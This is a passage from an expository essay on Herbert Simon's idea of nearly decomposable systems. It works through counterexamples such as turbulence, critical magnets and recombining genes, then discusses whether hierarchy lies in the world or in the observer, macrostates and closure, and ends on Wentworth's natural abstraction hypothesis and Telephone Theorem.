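Engineers therefore average the flow over larger cells. Suppose the air in one cell moves at speed 1 everywhere, while half the air in another cell is still and the other half moves at speed 2. Both cells have an average speed of 1, but the average of the squared speed is 1 in the first cell and 2 in the second. The equations of fluid motion contain products of velocities, so the two cells will affect their neighbours differently, and the averaged equations need an extra term to account for variation within each cell. *Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to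 fluid turbulence* (2025) explains that the averaged flow generally does not determine this term, so researchers have to make further assumptions to estimate it. A common choice is to treat the small eddies as additional viscosity. *Exact Finite-Horizon Memory, Conditioning, and Dissipative Decay in Coarse Upwind Finite-Volume Prediction* (2026) explains that removing the small scales generically introduces memory and fluctuating forces, which also appear in the Mori-Zwanzig formalism.

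Turbulence is also the usual example of chaos, in which small initial differences lead to large ones later. Simon discussed chaos in the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* but did not change his view of nearly decomposable systems. The blog post *Simon on complexity* objects that nonlinearity makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. It suggests that small events, such as a broken phone chain or a leader's defection, may have affected whether a city rose up during the Arab Spring.

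A chaotic system can still have a good summary. The collisions in a gas are chaotic, but the pressure in a room is steady because vast numbers of collisions average out before the pressure in the next room changes much. In a turbulent flow, the largest eddies change about as slowly as the averages engineers want to predict, so the eddies don't average out before those averages change.

### A magnet at its critical point

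In a magnet, each atom has a magnetic moment, and neighbouring moments have less energy when they point the same way. The Ising model simplifies this by letting each moment point only up or down. Heat disturbs the alignment. The correlation length is the distance over which one moment's direction tends to match another's. Above the critical temperature, or Curie temperature, this length is finite. It grows as roughly the −2/3 power of the gap to the critical temperature, so a gap ten times smaller makes it nearly five times longer. At the critical temperature it is infinite.

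In a two-dimensional Ising model, magnetic moments interact only with their nearest neighbours, yet at the critical temperature their directions are correlated at every distance. The correlation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the distance, so moments 1,000 atoms apart still have about 18 per cent of the correlation between neighbours. If the correlation length were ten atoms, they would have practically none. Liquids have critical points too. At 218 atmospheres and its critical temperature, water contains drops of liquid and bubbles of steam of every size, which scatter light and make it look milky.

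Structural measures do not reveal the problem. A square of 100 by 100 moments has 400 links to the outside, out of 40,000 link-ends, so its conductance is 0.01. A block in the four-state example with c = 0.02 has the same conductance, and aggregation works well there. But adjacent blocks in the magnet share 100 links, and when most of the moments in one block point up, these links together favour the same direction in the next.

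Averaging only once can give wrong predictions, as an early theory by Lev Landau shows. Landau assumed that only fluctuations on the scale of atoms matter, as in ordinary fluid mechanics. His theory predicts that just below the critical temperature, magnetisation grows as the square root of how far the temperature is below it, but experiments give a power of about 1/3. When a magnet warms from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent below the critical temperature, the theory predicts that its magnetisation falls tenfold, but it actually falls less than fivefold. According to Wilson, Landau's picture would be correct in a world with more than four dimensions.

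### Genes and recombination

In Shpak and colleagues' work on evolution, the blocks are groups of similar genotypes, not groups of genes. Most models of evolving sequences assume about one mutation per genome per generation, and at that rate the aggregate description is unlikely to be a close approximation. A much lower rate keeps offspring in their parents' block but does not guarantee a separation of timescales.

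Their example of a flat landscape, in which all genotypes are equally fit, shows why. They classified it as decomposable under very low mutation for almost any choice of blocks. But lowering the mutation rate slows changes inside a block as much as changes between blocks. If every gene has two versions and mutates at rate μ, the patterns fade at rates of 2μ, 4μ, 6μ and so on, whose ratios do not depend on μ. In their test with five genes, the aggregate estimate had an error of about 0.08, and lowering the mutation rate did not reduce it.

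Sexual reproduction makes near-decomposability even less likely. Suppose half of a population carries version 0 of some gene and the other half carries version 1, with each half forming a block. If mating is random, half of an individual's mates come from the other block, and half of the offspring of those pairs belong to that block. A quarter of the individual's offspring therefore belong to the other block. Shpak and colleagues conclude that near-decomposability is unlikely if recombination occurs in every generation, unless something restricts recombination. They leave open whether a preference for similar mates would be enough.

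A summary that does not use blocks can work instead. If the fitness effects of different genes multiply, and the versions of one gene occur independently of the versions of another, the frequency of each version is enough to predict evolution. For 20 genes with two versions each, this replaces more than a million genotype frequencies with 20 numbers, one per gene. Recombination helps make the versions independent by breaking up associations between genes.

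Strong interactions between genes can also make the frequencies of individual gene versions a poor summary of a population. Suppose two genes each have versions 0 and 1, and genotypes 00 and 11 have a fitness of 1, while 01 and 10 have a fitness of 0.5. If one population is half 00 and half 11, and another is half 01 and half 10, every version has a frequency of one half in both, but the first population leaves twice as many offspring.

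### Integrated mechanisms

Biologists often explain an organ or a cell by finding out which part does which job. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, call this strategy decomposition and localization, and examine cases where it fails because nature is less decomposable than scientists assumed. According to Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, scientists often start by crediting one part with a whole ability, as Paul Broca credited an area of the frontal cortex with speech. Later they find that several parts share the work, and then that there is feedback among those parts. Bechtel and Richardson call a mechanism with this kind of feedback an integrated system.

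The governor that regulated James Watt's steam engines is a small example. As the flywheel speeds up, two arms on a spindle swing outwards and start closing the steam valve, which slows the wheel. The wheel's speed, the position of the arms and the opening of the valve continually affect one another, so no part is nearly independent of the others even in the short run, and Simon's first proposition does not apply. An engineer can still describe what each part does. The valve controls the steam, and the arms turn the wheel's speed into a movement that operates the valve.

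Bechtel makes the same point about the macaque monkey's visual system. Felleman and van Essen divided it into 32 brain areas with about 300 connections, roughly a third of those possible, but different areas still process colour, shape and movement. Bechtel calls this combination weak modularity. It allows a researcher to assign tasks to parts, but gives no reason to expect that one number can represent each part. Timescale separation may still exist in some brain systems. Bechtel discusses Terrence Deacon's proposal that areas involved in language settle quickly when they are close together and more slowly when they are far apart.

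White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that near-decomposability is the wrong test for biochemical pathways and that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the effects of feedback. He asks instead whether each part follows the same causal law inside the pathway as in isolation. The governor nearly passes this test, because its arms swing out by almost the same amount at a given speed whether or not they are connected to the valve. White thinks many pathways would fail it, because the laws their parts follow depend heavily on context. If so, studying the parts separately would mislead biologists even if the links between them were few. Silberstein and Chemero go further in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, arguing that neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither decomposition nor localization.

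### Parts that connect to everything

Some systems are hard to divide because one part can interact with all the others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception and language probably use specialised modules but thinking and forming beliefs may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives his two reasons. Any belief may be relevant to any other, so botany could in principle constrain astronomy. Support for a belief also depends on features of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. Fodor considered this bad news for cognitive science, which needs nature to have "joints to carve it at".

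Peter Carruthers replied that a module may use some outside information, as long as it can't use all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply does not affect Fodor's argument about his own, stricter kind of module. Simon's account needs only the looser kind, since near-decomposability permits weak links between parts. Near-decomposability also depends on how often and how strongly parts interact, not on whether they could interact. Someone who could connect botany with astronomy but does so only once a decade has two weakly coupled bodies of belief.

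The simplicity of a whole belief system is harder to accommodate. Blocks in a nearly decomposable system may influence one another through aggregates, and simplicity is a kind of aggregate, but it is not the sum of a separate score for each theory. One law of gravity covers both falling apples and orbiting planets, so the two theories are simpler together than their separate complexities would suggest. To judge the simplicity of the whole, a person has to know what the theories have in common, and separate scores would not include that.

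Simon's own exception, the consumption sector of an economy, is easier to handle. He held that a commodity's price depends on the prices and quantities of a few others and on "a few other aggregate magnitudes", such as the average price level. Suppose households always spend 60 per cent of their income on food and 40 per cent on clothing. If wages in the clothing industry fall by 10 million, spending on food falls by 6 million, whichever clothing firms cut pay. Food producers therefore need to know only total income, and an economist can add it as one shared variable to an otherwise nearly decomposable system. This stops working if low-paid workers spend a larger share of their income on food than managers do, because the fall in food spending then depends on whose pay fell.

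### Merging the blocks

If two blocks interact too strongly, a researcher can treat them as one. At c = 0.2, the four states form a block with a relaxation time of about 8 steps. If they are part of a larger system and have a 0.001 chance per step of leaving the block, the block settles more than a hundred times faster than it leaks, and its total probability represents it well. If the four states are the whole system, that total is always 1 and is useless for prediction.

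Merging parts into larger blocks also works for a magnet well above its critical temperature, where blocks much wider than the correlation length are almost independent. Closer to the critical temperature, the correlation length grows, so the blocks have to be larger. If the correlation length is 10 atoms at one temperature, it is about 1,000 atoms at a temperature a thousand times closer to the critical temperature. At the critical temperature itself, no block is large enough. Merging fails for a similar reason in a star cluster, where every star's gravity pulls on every other star.

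Merging also discards detail. Merging all 32 visual areas may produce a block that interacts more weakly with the rest of the brain, but that block would not help explain how the brain processes colour. In Simon's economy, merging consumption with every sector it strongly affects would leave almost nothing separate, so adding a shared variable works better.

### Changing the variables

Strongly coupled parts sometimes have independent combinations. Imagine two equal masses, each attached to its own wall by a spring of stiffness 1 and to the other mass by a spring of stiffness 10. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be their distances from their resting positions, and choose units in which each mass is 1. Then

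d²x<sub>1</sub>/dt² = −x<sub>1</sub> − 10(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

and x<sub>2</sub> obeys the mirror image. Now let S = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and D = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d²S/dt² = −S

d²D/dt² = −21D

Neither equation contains the other variable, however stiff the joining spring is. S describes the masses moving together, and D describes them moving in opposite directions at about 4.6 times the frequency. Physicists call these patterns normal modes. To study only the slow, shared movement, one can average out D and keep S, even though the masses are strongly coupled.

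This also improves the four-state example at c = 0.2. Let p be the probability of a state. Whatever the starting state, (p(A2) − p(B2)) + 0.48(p(A1) − p(B1)) is multiplied by 0.87 at every step. It is a better aggregate variable than the difference between the block totals, which counts A1 and A2 equally. But the next eigenvalue is still 0.5, so the faster-decaying patterns take several steps to become negligible. In a larger system, independent modes are a useful summary only if a few of them are enough.

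The method also relies on linear equations. Suppose each wall spring exerts an extra force of −x³ on its mass. The equation for S becomes

d²S/dt² = −S − (S³ + 3SD²)/4

and D affects S again. The extra force acts on each mass separately, so it is simple in terms of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, but the joining spring is simple only in terms of S and D. Wilson met the same difficulty in the theory of fields, where one part of the energy is simple in terms of waves and another in terms of the field at each point. He looked for a compromise in small packets of waves. He also noted that clever changes of variables had solved special cases, including Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the two-dimensional Ising model, but not turbulence as a whole or most strongly interacting fields.

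### Renormalization

Leo Kadanoff suggested treating each 2 × 2 × 2 cube of atoms in a magnet near its critical point as a single magnetic moment that interacts with the neighbouring cubes. The new system resembles the old one, but it may have a different effective temperature and magnetic field. A physicist can then group the cubes into larger cubes and repeat the process. Unlike Simon's blocks, these cubes are strongly coupled at every stage.

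We can work this idea out exactly for a line of moments. Let v be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. Correlations multiply along the line, so moments two places apart have a correlation of v². Removing every second moment therefore leaves a line of the same kind, with v² in place of v. Starting from v = 0.9, repeated removals give 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19. Every link has the same strength, so no grouping of the line into equal blocks is more natural than any other, but the single number v describes the line at each scale.

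The value v = 1 is a fixed point because removing moments leaves it unchanged. If v starts 0.001 below 1, it is about 0.002 below after one removal and 0.004 below after two, so the difference grows with scale. Other details disappear. For example, if the links alternate between 0.95 and 0.85, one removal leaves every link at 0.8075. An explanation by the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) uses the standard terms "relevant" for parameters that grow with scale and "irrelevant" for those that shrink. Only the relevant ones affect what people can observe in a large piece of matter near its critical point.

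In three dimensions, each step creates more complicated interactions, and Wilson warned that an exact description might need thousands of parameters. The calculation becomes manageable close to four dimensions, so he expanded in powers of ε = 4 − d, where d is the number of dimensions (this ε is unrelated to the coupling). A simplified version in his lecture gives an exponent of 0.6 for the correlation length in three dimensions, compared with Landau's 0.5 and a measured value of about 2/3. The approach explains why boiling liquids, magnets and alloys have the same exponents at their critical points, since systems with very different atoms can approach the same fixed point. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Wilson's award described critical phenomena as solved and turbulence as unsolved.

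Simon's aggregate variables can be used to forecast an individual system, as when the average temperatures of a building's rooms are enough to forecast how those temperatures will change. The relevant parameters in renormalization give only average properties. For a magnet, these include how its magnetisation grows below the critical temperature, but not how the pattern of up and down regions in a particular piece will change.

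Normal modes and the relevant parameters of a magnet, like conservation laws, can summarise strongly coupled systems. Near-decomposability is sufficient for good summaries under the theorem's conditions, but not necessary. For nearly decomposable systems, the theorem specifies which variables to use, one for each block, and how to calculate their behaviour from the parts. In other systems, researchers must find suitable variables by other means, and for turbulent eddies they still rely on approximations that no comparable theorem guarantees.

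## Whether the hierarchy lies in the world or in the observer

Turbulent air and critical magnets are well-known systems without weakly coupled parts. Simon suspected that people may overlook others, because following every interaction in such a system would take more memory and calculation than anyone has. He therefore asked whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because the aspects of it that are not "elude our understanding and observation". He did not try to settle the question in his 1962 lecture, but he thought the first answer was "at least half the truth" because of the watchmaker argument. That argument makes hierarchy likely whether or not anyone is observing, although it explains stable parts better than it explains the weak links between them.

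Scientists could greatly overestimate how common nearly decomposable systems are if those systems are easier to understand. If 100 of 1,000 complex systems are nearly decomposable, and scientists understand 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the other 900, they understand 90 of each kind. Anyone who judged by these 180 systems would conclude that half of all complex systems are nearly decomposable, when only a tenth are.

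Simon also described a habit that could make things look more hierarchic than they are. The psychologist George Miller found that people drawing faces nearly always drew the outline first, then the eyes, nose and mouth, and then details such as pupils and lashes. Simon inferred that people store what they know like a topical outline. Such an outline can record relations among the main parts and within each part, but not between details of different parts, so people tend to lose those. In a smile, for example, the corners of the mouth and the skin around the eyes move together. Simon thought a trained artist keeps more of this information than a child does.

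Simon was less cautious in a footnote about the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued that the fine structure of a cell's molecules would eventually influence the cell at every level and could not be averaged out. Simon replied that the features controlling slow development can be separated from those controlling fast metabolism. That is true if the cell is nearly decomposable, but Elsasser was in effect denying that it is.

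### How short a description can be

A complex object need not have a complex description. Simon's example is an array of 64 letters:

```
A B M N R S H I
C D O P T U J K
M N A B H I R S
O P C D J K T U
R S H I A B M N
T U J K C D O P
H I R S M N A B
J K T U O P C D
```

The square with AB above CD occurs four times, so one can call it *a* and write *a* instead. With a slash between the upper and lower rows, the whole array becomes:

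- a = AB/CD, m = MN/OP, r = RS/TU, h = HI/JK
- w = am/ma, x = rh/hr
- array = wx/xw

Each of the seven definitions has a name and four other symbols, so the description takes 35 symbols instead of 64. The saving depends partly on the vocabulary. Someone who named only horizontal pairs, such as AB and MN, would need 57 symbols, 24 to define the eight pairs and 33 for the array. But the arrangement of the letters determines how much each vocabulary can save. If no part of the array could be inferred from any other, the simplest description would be the array itself.

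Simon called this kind of pattern redundancy and listed three forms of it. First, hierarchic systems usually contain only a few kinds of parts, as proteins do with their twenty amino acids. Second, recoding can reveal a simple rule, such as "add 2" for the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The third form is near-decomposability, which Simon generalised into the "empty world hypothesis". If most things are only weakly connected with most others, a description can leave out most of the links. Simon compared this to saying that a cupboard is bare without listing everything it might have contained.

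His table of heat flows shows the size of the saving. The eight cubicles form 28 pairs, but only 13 share a wall or partition, and only five of those exchange heat strongly. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, the other eight exchanges matter only as two totals, 6 for the wall between rooms A and B and 6 for the wall between B and C.

However, a short description is not evidence of weakly coupled blocks. The insulated row of 100 cells has equal links between only 99 of its 4,950 pairs of cells, so one sentence describes it completely. But it does not divide into blocks that settle faster than they interact. Conversely, a building in which every room has its own irregular layout could be nearly decomposable and still take a long time to describe. Simon explains why a hierarchic world would be easier to understand, but people could also understand a world that was merely repetitive.

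### Three claims about one system

Someone who calls a hierarchy real may mean that the dynamics have a gap between fast and slow patterns, that a particular grouping of the parts matches that gap, or that people would choose that grouping. The four-state example with c = 0.002 shows that these are different claims.

The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.998, 0.5 and 0.498. The gap between 0.998 and 0.5 follows from the transition probabilities and does not depend on whether anyone groups the states into blocks A and B. The four states can be divided into two pairs in three ways. For each division, the table gives the largest difference in the chance of leaving a group between two states in that group, and the share of an initial imbalance between the groups that remains after ten steps.

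| Grouping | Largest difference in chance of leaving | Eigenvalue of the two-group chain | Imbalance left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By letter: A1, A2 and B1, B2 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 98% |
| By number: A1, B1 and A2, B2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Crosswise: A1, B2 and A2, B1 | 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.1% |

All three groupings give a small Markov chain that is at least nearly accurate, and the grouping by number is exactly lumpable. But only the grouping by letter separates the slow pattern from the fast ones. The transition probabilities therefore determine whether a grouping matches the gap, so one can check this without asking what anybody finds natural.

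Whether people would choose the grouping by letter is a question of psychology. The names of the states make that choice easy here, but if they were called P, Q, R and S in a random order, a reader would have to look for the blocks. Someone interested only in the next two or three steps might also reasonably prefer the grouping by number.

### Organisms that divide in several ways

The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued for decades that living things often have more than one good decomposition. He began with a reply to Simon, *Complexity and Organization* (Wimsatt 1974). He later connected his view to a distinction made by the biologist Richard Levins, who had described a kind of system whose subsystems evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". Wimsatt proposed two notions for analysing such systems. Descriptive complexity is how poorly different ways of dividing a system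 match one another, and interactional complexity is how far causes in the system cross those divisions.

An anatomist counts the pancreas as one organ, but a physiologist assigns it to two systems, because some of its cells make digestive enzymes and others release insulin into the blood. *Parts as proxies* (2014) similarly argues that functional units in organisms do not always coincide with discrete structures, and gives the example of the fight-or-flight response, which seems to be spread widely through the body.

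Wimsatt later warned that people are easily fooled by aggregativity, the simple additive dependence of a whole on its parts. Approximations can exaggerate it, and so can extending a result from one decomposition to another where it does not hold. In Simon's building, for example, someone who relied on one thermometer per room in the first few minutes would miss large differences between cubicles.

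The choice of decomposition is still not arbitrary. Wimsatt defends a minimal scientific realism and, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses robustness to judge what is real. Roughly, a feature is robust if several independent methods detect it. On this view, organisms have several decompositions because of how they are built, and observers choose among them for their own purposes. Cilliers similarly suggested, in his introduction to Simon's lecture, that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. The two masses joined by a stiff spring are an example, since the masses don't move independently of each other but the sum and difference of their positions do.

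Philosophers of biology have questioned the idea of levels more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology*, by Markus Eronen and Daniel Brooks, reports that no general definition is widely accepted, that several authors now offer only local accounts, and that others doubt the idea is useful at all. Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill have proposed using scale instead, with "quasi-levels" wherever certain causes tend to dominate. James DiFrisco has argued that temporal scale alone can serve the purposes people use levels for.

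These proposals cast more doubt on the picture of one ladder from atoms to societies than on near-decomposability. Simon's blocks depend on the rates of interaction within one system, so they do not have to match the levels of a universal ladder. DiFrisco's proposal is close to Simon's in this respect. But the doubts do apply to Simon's sequence of organs, tissues and cells, which he presented as an obvious hierarchy without measuring interactions.

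Other critics trace the hierarchy to the people who describe it. *Simon on Hierarchy* (Foss, 2006) summarises a paper by Philip Agre, who read Simon's lecture as a response to general systems theory and its emphasis on self-organisation. Agre also thought the lecture reflected the management culture of its day, which Foss associates with Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary and an advocate of central, quantitative planning. Agre concluded that the patterns Simon noticed "became visible within the larger context of the time".

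This may well explain why Simon looked for hierarchy in 1962 and which examples occurred to him. It doesn't affect the aggregation theorem or how quickly a room warms up. In a comment on Foss's post, Joe Mahoney also pointed out that Simon's hierarchy is an arrangement of subsystems that either markets or authority could coordinate.

Some of Simon's followers treated hierarchy as partly dependent on the observer. In a description of the field reposted in the P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory*, Timothy Allen names Simon as one of the field's sources and writes that it puts "significant emphasis upon the observer". *A Critical Evaluation of the Concept of Hierarchy* (1991), a dissertation that appraises Simon's claims, notes that people can conceptualise the same system in different ways.

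### Macrostates that predict their own future

Physicists face a similar question about macrostates, which describe a system by a few large-scale quantities such as pressure and temperature. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, reject both the view that macrostates only record an observer's ignorance and the view that they belong wholly to the system. On the first view, an ice cube would melt if someone became ignorant enough about it. On the second, only one level of description would be correct, but physicists can accurately describe the same fluid by its overall temperature and pressure or, in more detail, by its density at each point.

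In their account, the observers choose what to measure, and the dynamics determines whether those measurements make a good macrostate. The test is whether the present measurements predict future ones as well as the entire record of past measurements does. If they don't, the observers have to add another variable. For example, the present position of a ball moving at constant speed is not enough to predict where it will be next, but its position and velocity together are.

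Observers should also drop distinctions that don't improve their predictions. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules have no head or tail, so recording whether one points up or down adds nothing. Grouping together all past records that lead to the same forecast gives what Shalizi and Moore call causal states. For a given choice of measurements, these are the coarsest groups that predict as well as the full record, and they are unique apart from cases of probability zero.

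Without the requirement to predict the chosen measurements, an observer could put every possible state into a single group and correctly predict that the system would stay there.

We can apply the method to two observers of the four-state chain. One sees only the number of the current state, 1 or 2. The number switches with probability 0.25 at every step, whatever happened before, so this observer needs exactly two causal states. The other sees only the letter, and the chance that the letter changes depends slightly on how long ago it last changed. If the system has just arrived from B, it must be in A1, the state that connects to B, and its chance of going straight back is 0.002. If it has been in block A for ten steps, the chance is about 0.001. Strictly, this observer needs a separate causal state for every number of steps since the last crossing.

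The letter alone would be enough for almost any purpose, because ignoring the history changes each forecast by at most 0.001. Ando and Simon's theorem explains why such errors stay small when the coupling is weak. The definition of causal states requires forecasts to match exactly, so it does not pick out Simon's blocks by itself.

Shalizi and Moore also compare levels by their predictive efficiency, the share of the information in a description that helps to predict the description's own future. For the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, measured every millisecond, stating the value takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the next value, so the efficiency is 87 per cent. For a complete description of the argon's molecules, measured every nanosecond, it is about 50 per cent.

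A full description of the four-state chain takes 2 bits, and about 59 per cent of that helps to predict the next state. The grouping by letter takes 1 bit and is about 99 per cent efficient. The grouping by number also takes 1 bit but is only about 19 per cent efficient, even though it is the only one of the two groupings that is exactly closed. Predictive efficiency is therefore highest for Simon's blocks, the grouping by letter, and this result does not depend on what people prefer.

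The observer still chooses the time between measurements. Anyone who measured the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year would find the readings useless for prediction. Shalizi and Moore conclude that each question about a system has a definite answer but that nothing in the physics ranks the questions. They also admit they cannot explain why some macroscopic variables, especially temperature, are useful for almost everything.

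### Levels that run by themselves

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a self-contained level with a computer program. When a program sets c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on the electrons in the transistors. The paper defines several ways in which a large-scale description can be independent of small-scale details in this sense.

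A level is informationally closed if someone who knows its entire past could not predict its future any better by also learning the microscopic details. Causal closure is about control, and holds if every microscopic distinction that matters for the level's future is already visible at that level. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two conditions are equivalent. Computational closure is weaker, and holds if merging the causal states of the microscopic system gives the causal states of the large-scale one. The guarantees about control require a microscopic description that omits nothing relevant.

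One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with some fixed probability. If there are 40 molecules and 30 are on the left, the chosen molecule is on the left three times out of four, whichever 30 they are. The number on the left is therefore a closed level with 41 possible values, whereas there are about a trillion ways to assign the individual molecules to the chambers.

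This result does not depend on weak coupling between blocks. Such coupling is also absent from their example of a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which neurons generally connect to all the others. If the network stores five patterns, five numbers, each measuring how closely the current activity resembles one pattern, are enough to predict how those resemblances will change, however many neurons there are.

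Even in their example of a random walk on a network with weakly linked communities, the closure of the community level does not depend on the links being weak. They assume that all links within communities have one weight and all links between communities have another. If each node has links of weight 100 to the 9 others in its community and of weight 1 to the 70 nodes outside, a moving walker leaves the community with probability 70/970, or about 7 per cent. The community labels form a closed level because this probability is the same at every node, and they would still do so if the links between communities were the stronger ones. With uneven weights, the closure would generally be only approximate.

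*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), a later paper by Rosas, derives self-contained levels from symmetries. Several of the examples above fit this account. Swapping two molecules does not change the behaviour of the gas. Swapping the letters A and B leaves the four-state table unchanged, which is why the grouping by number is exactly closed. Of the 15 ways to group four states, it is the only one that is exactly closed, apart from merging all of them or none. Accepting only exactly closed levels would mean rejecting Simon's blocks.

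Approximate closure is therefore more useful for nearly decomposable systems. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures how far a large-scale model fails to reproduce the summarised behaviour of the microscopic one, and how poorly a large-scale state stands in for the detailed states it summarises. It treats a summary as usable only if both errors are small.

The grouping by number does poorly on the second test. After ten steps from a start in A1, the probabilities of A1, A2, B1 and B2 are about 0.494, 0.495, 0.007 and 0.005. The block totals and local equilibria alone give estimates of 0.494, 0.494, 0.006 and 0.006. The totals by number alone, each divided evenly between A and B as at equilibrium, give an estimate of 0.25 for every state.

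Closure also includes cases that nobody would call a level of organisation, such as a variable that is pure noise. Nothing in the microscopic state helps to predict it, so it is trivially closed. Rosas and colleagues, who give this example, exclude such cases by comparing causal states, since pure noise has only one. They use the same method to count two exact copies of a process once. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that consistency, lumpability and causal closure do not measure what a large-scale description contributes beyond the small-scale one, and gives an example of a fully consistent summary with no causal contribution of its own. The objection matters for claims that the higher level does something extra, but Simon claimed only that a few variables are enough for prediction.

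Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to recorded data, because a large system may have a huge number of causal states to estimate. Their examples are mathematical models whose rules are known in advance.

### Evidence that could separate the two

Partition algorithms offer some evidence that the hierarchy lies in the world, because they divide a system using only the strengths of its links, without human categories. For example, the severability measure of Yu and colleagues picked out the Krebs cycle with no information about what biochemists call a cycle. This is stronger evidence than a biochemist's opinion, but people had still chosen which reactions to include.

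Many programs return groups even for random networks, so an algorithm's output also needs to be checked. The most direct check is the one Yu and colleagues made on the electric power network, where they replaced a proposed block with a single state and watched the rest of the system. The result of such a test does not depend on whether anyone finds the division natural.

Simon's worry about what escapes observation requires a different test. Researchers would have to choose systems before knowing whether anyone understands them, for example by taking every network in a database, and then report how many have a spectral gap. They could also test whether the blocks persist as the data improve. People tend to record strong and well-studied links first, and missing links can raise a network's modularity score. Blocks that came from incomplete observation should therefore fade as new links are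 added, whereas the measurements should level off if the blocks belong to the system. Findings about modularity may not hold up with better data. Takemoto, for example, could not confirm the relationship between habitat and modularity in bacteria with newer data.

Experimenters could also replace the eight thermometer readings in Simon's building with eight independent mixtures of those readings. The mixtures decay at the same set of rates, so the gap between fast and slow rates does not depend on which complete set of variables they record. The division into rooms is more sensitive to this choice, because it refers to particular cubicles and the mixtures do not correspond to single cubicles. Of the three claims, the existence of a gap therefore depends least on the observer.

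To test what people would choose, experimenters could show volunteers the temperature records of a building, with the cubicles renamed and listed in random order, and ask them to sort the cubicles into groups. Volunteers who could group the cubicles by room from the records alone would be responding to the dynamics. If they succeeded only when they could see a floor plan, they would be relying on spatial layout.

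## The natural-abstraction argument from locality

Wentworth's argument starts from the premise that things act directly only on their neighbours. Anything that affects a distant place therefore has to pass through whatever lies in between, and noise wipes out most of the detail on the way. Only the few quantities that survive the noise can matter far away, so different observers should end up tracking roughly the same ones.

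Wentworth calls that conclusion the natural abstraction hypothesis. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed Wentworth's work and separated two claims that people sometimes conflate. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions are functions of redundant information, which an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system.

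The rotation speed of a gear is redundant in this sense because any small patch of the gear is enough to calculate it. The speed is the patch's average velocity divided by its distance from the axle. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because no distant patch reveals it. Similarly, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. The movement of each hair on the cat also affects the mouse slightly, but not in a way the mouse could predict.

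A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, and so is any weighted sum of the two. Wentworth expects minds to learn the speed and the temperature and ignore the weighted sums. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem that supports this part of the hypothesis.

### Layers between a cause and its effects

A set of variables is a Markov blanket if someone who knows their values can learn nothing more about what lies inside by examining what lies outside. A thin shell of air and radiation around a hot toaster is an example. The toaster can affect a thermometer across the kitchen only through that shell, then through a slightly larger shell, and so on. A blanket can also separate the past from the future. Someone who knows the complete state of a sealed box of gas at noon can learn nothing more about what will happen in the box that afternoon by examining what happened in it that morning.

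Wentworth argues that even starlight, which may seem to reach the eye directly, crosses every layer in between, and that space is empty enough to preserve it almost perfectly.

Small losses add up over many layers. Suppose each person in a line passes on a yes or a no, and reverses it by mistake 1 per cent of the time. After a hundred steps, the message matches the original only 57 per cent of the time. It carries about 0.013 bits of information about the original, whereas a reliable yes or no carries 1 bit. Wentworth concluded that in the long run information is either "perfectly conserved or completely lost".

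### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named his 2021 result after the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The source M<sub>0</sub> and the successive layers M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on form a Markov chain, in which each layer depends on the source only through the layer before it. The mutual information between the source and a layer is the average number of bits by which learning the layer reduces uncertainty about the source. It cannot rise from one layer to the next, because everything a layer reveals about the source came through the previous layer. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off.

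Consider what happens once it has levelled off. Let a be a value of M<sub>n</sub> and b a value of M<sub>n+1</sub> that can occur together. Someone who knows both will estimate the source from a alone, because b adds nothing to a. But the step from a to b no longer loses any information, so b alone must lead to the same estimate. If f<sub>n</sub> stands for the rule that turns the value of a layer into an estimate of the source, then

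f<sub>n</sub>(M<sub>n</sub>) = f<sub>n+1</sub>(M<sub>n+1</sub>)

Wentworth uses "deterministic constraint" to mean a quantity that neighbouring layers share exactly. If the layers are successive snapshots of gas in a sealed, insulated box, they share the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules, while collisions scramble almost everything else.

The layers need to share the quantity exactly only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of typical size σ in every cut. No two pieces match exactly, but the tenth layer has 1,024 pieces, and their average length differs from the ninth layer's by only about 0.03σ. However many layers follow, the average still measures the original length with an error of about σ. Information can therefore survive noisy copying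 if there are enough copies.

The states of the four-state chain at successive steps also form layers. If all four starting states are equally likely, the starting state contains 2 bits of information. With c = 0.002, the current state carries 1.18 of those bits after one step, 0.92 after ten, 0.19 after 350 and practically none after 3,000. The information falls to zero in the limit because the system can eventually leave its block through the door, so nothing is conserved exactly. If the door were closed, the limit would be 1 bit, the identity of the block.

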